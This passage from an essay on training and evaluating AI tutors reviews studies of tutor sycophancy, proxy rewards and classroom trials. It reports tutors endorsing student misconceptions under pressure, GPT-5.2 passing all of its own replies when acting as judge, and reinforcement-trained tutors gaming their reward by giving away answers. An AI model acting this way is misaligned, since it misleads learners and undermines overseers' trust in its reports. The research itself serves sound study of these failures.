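If students are usually right, a student's guess is evidence about the answer, and a model that isn't sure could reasonably give it some weight. But a student who asks a tutor to check her work wants a second opinion, and a tutor that leans on her guess is partly giving her own opinion back to her. Arvin had the models answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle a wrong guess in a longer conversation.

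### When a student pushes back

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested longer conversations with newer models. Its benchmark, EduFrameTrap, covers 360 families of misconceptions in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then presses it to agree. She uses advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson, says that her notes support her, or pleads not to be told she is wrong, and she sounds unsure, fairly confident or very confident. The three kinds of pressure and three levels of confidence give nine versions of each misconception, for a total of 3,240 conversations.

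The main results come from 2,268 of these conversations, which the researchers set aside for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors. A tutor failed if its reply to the student's pressure endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 failed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
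| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| **All conversations** | **14.2%** | **14.0%** |

Both tutors failed in about one conversation in seven, but they had different weaknesses. The student's confidence usually made little difference. The main exception was that Claude gave in to jargon 27% of the time when the student sounded unsure.

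The failure rates depend heavily on who judges the replies. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them, and they disagreed about 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 9.3% of Claude's. GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as failures. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disputed replies themselves and counted 520 as failures.

The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and found 10 more failures. If the same share of the unchecked passes were failures, the overall failure rate would be about 23%, not 14%. But the researchers had already argued that sycophancy is dangerous, and reviewers more sceptical of that view might have passed some of the replies the researchers failed.

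OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so today's rates may be quite different. The results also can't show that training on approval caused the failures, because the researchers didn't test versions of the models trained without it.

#### When giving way is good teaching

Kasneci and Kasneci discuss several reasonable objections to treating every retreat as a failure. A tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions. If a student's physics notes round the acceleration due to gravity to 10 m/s², a tutor that insists on 9.81 will confuse her, and she might lose marks. Softening a correction can also be sound teaching, because blunt criticism makes some students give up, and feedback can lower performance.

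Kasneci and Kasneci agree that tact and deference are often appropriate. They say their benchmark counts a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception uncorrected or blurs it. That rule works for clear cases. A tutor that says "lots of people think that, so let's test it" is gentle but still corrects the student, while one that says "your way works too" leaves the error in place.

But the number of disputed replies suggests that many cases aren't clear, and better labels wouldn't show how those replies affect students. If a full correction would make a student quit, she might learn more from a partial one that keeps her working. EduFrameTrap involved no real students, and its creators say it isn't direct evidence of harm to learning.

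A less convincing objection is that sycophancy is an ordinary quality problem, which existing tests of factual accuracy can catch. If each question is asked only once, a test can't detect a tutor that gives the right answer and then abandons it when a student complains.

### Students who couldn't tell the difference

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy on real learners, though only 24 of them. The students, all novices in machine learning, tried to fix two programs with four planted errors each, using a different chatbot for each program. The researchers designed the chatbots to be alike except that one supported the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students also took quizzes about the task before and after, which showed whether their beliefs had changed.

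Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse at the task with the sycophantic chatbot than with the other one. They relied on both chatbots to a similar degree but followed more bad advice from the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

This result supports the claim that students won't notice when a tutor is holding them back, but not the claim that agreeing with students earns higher ratings. Training on these ratings would have neither favoured nor discouraged the chatbot's sycophancy. With only 24 students, Bo and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Their sycophantic chatbot also agreed with students without flattering them more than the other chatbot did, which may be why students didn't like it more.

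The researchers controlled this chatbot's sycophancy through instructions, so the experiment can't show whether training on approval would have made it sycophantic. Meta and OpenAI trained on approval but didn't report what users learned. None of these studies tested what real students could do without a tutor after using one trained on students' trust or ratings.

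## Training and judging tutors on learning

A developer who won't train a tutor on students' approval needs another way to score its replies. The ideal measure would be what a student can do alone a week later, but those results come too late and too rarely to score the thousands of replies that training requires. Researchers have therefore tried quicker proxies for learning, but a tutor can learn to exploit these too.

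### Predicting the student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded replies that seemed likely to be followed by a correct answer. They started with written conversations about maths problems that a student had got wrong. For each tutor turn, they collected four candidate replies: one from a human tutor, one from GPT-4o and one from each of two smaller models, the weaker of which mainly supplied bad examples.

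They then scored every candidate twice. One program read the conversation and estimated the probability *y* that the student's next answer would be right. GPT-4o gave a teaching-quality score *r*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, after checking whether the reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. The total was

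score = *wy* + (1 − *w*)*r*,

with *w* usually set to 0.5. If two candidates for the same turn differed by more than 0.1, they became a training pair, and preference training pushed a small open model towards the better one.

The trained model's replies had a 65% predicted chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the human tutors'. Its teaching-quality score almost matched GPT-4o's. But the program that made the predictions also supplied the training signal, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning that program's quirks. GPT-3.5 also played the students in these conversations, so the program was predicting the answers of a language model imitating a student.

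Scarlatos and colleagues asked two university students to rank replies without knowing their source. On average, the students ranked the trained model's replies first, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06), so this is weak evidence in the model's favor.

One published example shows what kind of reply scores well. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what Chloe paid. The human tutor mentioned the cost and told the student to try again, which gave a 33% predicted chance of a correct answer. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and left the rest to the student, which gave a 59% chance. The trained model asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which gave an 84% chance.

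GPT-4o gave the last two replies full marks for teaching quality, so the trained model's reply would score higher by 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.59), or 0.125, which is enough to form a training pair. But a student can halve 50 without seeing why the cost matters. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the model raised students' predicted success mainly by asking concrete, more manageable questions. Good teachers do this too, but a prediction of the student's next answer doesn't distinguish between a question that leads her to the idea and one that lets her answer without it.

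Results from real pupils suggest that a pupil's next answer after getting help can show which kind of help works better, but exaggerates the difference. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of Google's LearnLM in which 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 got help whenever they missed the first question of a maths unit. After a written hint, pupils got 65% of second attempts at the same question right. After a chat with LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked, they got 93% right. On the first question of the next unit, which pupils tried without help, the gap shrank from 28 percentage points to 10 (66% after a chat and 56% after a hint).

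### Rewarding success at the end of a conversation

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* points out that a tutor trained only on the next answer may simply give the solution away. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded the tutor only after the whole conversation. One small language model acted as the tutor and another as the student, and they held eight conversations about each maths problem. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times, and the share of correct answers, *s*, was the tutor's reward.

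A third model judged whether the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful. If any of its judgements was unfavourable, training subtracted a penalty *p*, leaving a reward of *s* − *p*. Suppose hints would raise the student's success rate to 60% and telling her the answer would raise it to 100%. With no penalty, telling her earns a reward of 1 and hinting earns 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5, telling her earns 0.5, so hinting earns more. In general, giving away the answer earns more than hinting only if it raises the success rate by more than *p*.

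| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the answer in nine conversations out of ten. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of that behaviour but lowered success by about five points. These results are direct evidence that optimisation can produce a harmful shortcut in tutoring, even when the target sounds like learning.

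The penalty works only on leaks that the judge detects. Success can't rise by more than 100 points, so with a penalty above 1, a detected leak should never increase the tutor's reward. At 1.25, a separate model still found leaks in 15% of conversations. The training judge may have missed them, and if so, a larger penalty would help little. With low penalties, the tutor also learned to give the student fragments such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to.

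More fundamentally, the measure of success is closer to assisted performance than to a learning gain, because the simulated student made its final attempts on the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still available to it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would be the true measure, and that they haven't validated their method with real students.

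A version of LearnLM raised the simulated student's success by only 4.3 points, less than the untrained model did, while giving away almost no answers. A developer who ranked tutors by simulated success would have put it near the bottom. Yet in British classrooms, LearnLM did at least as well as human tutors. The two results are hard to compare, because the versions may have differed and human tutors edited about a quarter of LearnLM's messages in class, but they are a reason not to choose a tutor by simulated success alone.

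### What simulated students get wrong

A language model playing a struggling student can often solve the problem without help, so a hint may seem to teach it something it could already do. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, list such "fake confusion" among five hazards of simulation, all of which tend to make the tutor look better than it is. Another is using related models for the student and the judge, since they may fail in the same ways.

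Simulated students may also be far too patient. Real pupils often tired of LearnLM's questions, and 44% of the human tutors' edits changed the pace to keep pupils from becoming exasperated. A tutor trained with a simulated student who politely answers 16 messages in a row cannot learn when to stop asking questions.

Better student simulators may help. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, built one that keeps a separate record of what each simulated student knows and gives the student traits such as perseverance and attention. They rewarded their tutor for eight qualities, including accuracy, adapting to the student and emotional support, and its score for not leaking answers rose from 41 to 77 out of 100. But they evaluated the tutor using another language model's scores and teachers' comparisons, not pupils' test results. A tutor might also fake emotional support with praise.

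### Choosing the next practice problem

The best evidence that training on a proxy can improve real learning comes from a system that chose students' practice problems. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed set of problems in each module, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

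The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, the highest level she could reach and how fast she was improving. After every problem, it updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts she needed and the quality of her conversation with the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted performance, and gave her the first problem in it. Once she had solved it, the algorithm planned again.

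At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without digital devices. The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28. The algorithm chose problems to raise its own estimate of mastery, which is a proxy for learning, but the researchers judged it by the exam, which played no part in that choice. If the estimates had risen without real learning, the exam results would have shown it.

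The result covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, because Chung and colleagues excluded those who dropped out, those they suspected of cheating and some whose programme wasn't comparable. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. Beginners gained 0.22 SD and students with some Python experience gained almost nothing, though by the published figures this difference could be due to chance.

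Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent around twice as long on them, according to The Hechinger Report. The algorithm may have worked mainly by giving students problems they were willing to struggle with. That is valuable in a voluntary course, where students decide how long to practise, but the result doesn't show that the adaptive group learned more per hour. These students had volunteered for a course that could help their college applications, so less motivated students might respond differently.

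### Why real tests are hard to train on

Training directly on real students' test results would avoid the need for simulated students, but it would be very expensive. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and held eight conversations about each, so one pass through them takes 80,000 conversations. At StudentBench's rate of $50 a session, 80,000 sessions with people would cost $4 million. A test score is also a single number that comes after a long conversation, so it doesn't show which of the tutor's 30 replies helped.

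A tutor trained on test scores could also teach to the test. In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues, the Socratic tutor's advantage appeared only on the types of problem that people had practised. If a developer rewarded scores on those types alone, the training would not encourage more general teaching, and scores might keep rising while students remained unable to solve unfamiliar problems. To fix this, the test would need kinds of problem that were absent from the tutor's training and unknown to its developer, not just the same questions with different numbers.

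Delaying the test makes cramming less rewarding, because students forget much of what they crammed. But some students don't come back, others study the topic elsewhere, and the tutor's effect may fade. If half of the effect fades before the delayed test, the trial needs four times as many students, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. By the usual formula, detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 400 students in each group, and detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,600.

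A developer can still train a tutor on fast proxies for learning, provided the finished tutor is judged by a test that students take later, without help, and that played no part in training. The test stays a reliable measure of learning only if the developer uses it sparingly. A developer who builds 50 tutors and keeps the one whose students score best on the same test is optimising for that test, even if the scores are never used in training.

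### What researchers usually measure

Few studies reach that standard. Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of conversational tutors built on language models, published through August 2026. They found that 87.5% evaluated teaching quality, for example by having experts or language models rate the tutor's replies, and 38.6% measured a later outcome for the learner or the task. Adak and colleagues also sorted the studies by the strongest claim about learners each could support.

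| Strongest evidence | Studies | Studies reaching at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies or components work as intended | 12 | 88 (100%) |
| Good teaching quality | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
| Later behaviour or task results | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
| Learning gains in real people | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
| Transfer to new material or delayed retention | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

More than half of the studies measured teaching quality but not learning. Teaching quality is weak evidence of learning because, in StudentBench, some tutors that experts marked down produced about as much learning as human tutors. The same doubt applies to Scarlatos and colleagues' scores. GPT-4o gave the human tutors' replies an average of 7.0 out of 10, partly because many just told the student to try again, but nobody tested whether students would have learned less from those replies.

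Adak and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as failure rates, since a study of how to simulate students doesn't need to measure learning. Their levels also describe the claim a study can support, not how well it was done. But even among the 34 studies that reported a later outcome, only ten measured learning in people, and only one met their strict criterion for testing transfer or retention.

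### The laboratories' own trials

Google's recent trials measure learning and use surveys mostly as a supplement. In the LearnLM trial, pupils tutored by LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor. The plausible range for the difference is from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM. One multiple-choice question is a small test, but it covered a new topic and pupils answered it without help.

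The same trial shows how little a satisfaction survey can add. Only 27 pupils answered the survey, and they rated how helpful the support was, not how much they trusted it. Those who had chatted with a tutor gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 and those who had read hints gave 3.6, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Eedi, the British maths platform that hosted the trial, has since begun a larger one with Google DeepMind. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial of 1,525 students at ten schools, divided into four groups, with 12 weeks of use followed by a standardised maths test. The trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, lists that test as the primary outcome and students' motivation, attitudes and belief in their own ability as secondary outcomes. Naming the main outcome in advance makes it harder to present a tutor as successful on popularity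 alone if the test scores disappoint.

Google has also tested Guided Learning, a teaching mode of its Gemini chatbot, for eight weeks with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the study as a randomised trial of progress in maths. Google Cloud reports that using the tool for at least 12 hours gave a gain equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 64th percentile, or about 0.36 SD. As with Khan Academy's figures, the heaviest users may not be typical, so a school deciding whether to adopt the tool also needs the average gain for everyone who was offered it.

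Google Cloud converts this gain into 1.8 to 2.5 years of extra learning. Chung and colleagues converted their 0.15 SD gain into six to nine months of schooling by assuming that students in a strong school system gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. On that assumption, Google's 0.36 SD would be 1.2 to 1.8 years. The conversion depends so much on the assumed pace of ordinary schooling that the standard deviations are safer to compare. Chung told The Hechinger Report that her conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

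### England's standards for schools

England's Department for Education regulates a tutor's behaviour more than its results. Under its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, products shouldn't give full solutions by default. They should start with hints, ask the learner for a first step and show a complete answer only after a genuine attempt. The harm that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey supports this approach. The Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues gives it less support, because students with unrestricted access to a tutor learned at least as much as those who had to read alone first. Starting with hints is a sensible default for homework, but the evidence doesn't show that it is always best.

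The standards also rule out several ways of gaining trust without earning it. Products shouldn't flatter users or show unjustified confidence, and the standards list "You can trust me" among the replies to avoid. The department doesn't ask suppliers to measure trust or satisfaction.

The standards are less definite about learning. The department expects suppliers to back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence" and publish a child-development impact plan that includes outcome measures, but it doesn't require them to test pupils without the product's help. It also expects products to report to teachers how often pupils hand their thinking over to the system. Signs of this include revealing a full solution or pasting text into an answer box.

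Those reports could help a teacher spot a pupil who never tries a problem, but they would make a poor target. They would count a pupil as avoiding the work if she pasted in a paragraph she wrote herself, but not if she typed out an answer from ChatGPT on her phone. A supplier could also improve its figures by making the "show solution" button harder to find. In March 2026 the education minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that AI in schools should support "genuine learning" (Parallel Parliament, *Education*, 2026). A standard requiring delayed, unassisted tests would come closer to checking whether pupils had genuinely learned.

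### A place for preferences and trust

Students' opinions can still be useful. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a benchmark for systems that learn which teaching style a student likes. The system shows two answers in different styles, such as a rigorous proof, a set of guiding questions or a short cheat sheet, and the student picks one. The paper's method closed nearly half of the gap between choosing styles at random and making the best possible choices.

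Puech and colleagues simulated all the students with language models and measured neither real satisfaction nor learning. They warn that the style a student prefers "need not be the one that best supports learning", and advise developers to combine preferences with measures of learning. If two styles taught a student equally well, her choices would still be a good guide to which one to use.

Trust can play a similar supporting role if developers measure it separately for correct and incorrect advice. They could plant a few errors among the tutor's answers and ask students how sure they are that a particular answer is right, before anyone tells them whether it is. The tutor would correct the planted errors soon afterwards. Here are two invented tutors, each of which gets one answer in ten wrong.

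| Students' average confidence | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| In correct answers | 80% | 84% |
| In incorrect answers | 80% | 44% |
| In all answers | 80% | 80% |

Students might rate these tutors equally in a general trust survey, but only tutor B's students can tell good advice from bad. Tutor A's developer needs to make errors easier to notice. If students had little confidence even in correct answers, the danger would instead be that they rely on the tutor too little.

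These figures don't measure learning, so they should accompany the results of an unassisted test, not replace them. The gap in confidence would also be a bad training target, because a tutor could widen it by making its mistakes more absurd.
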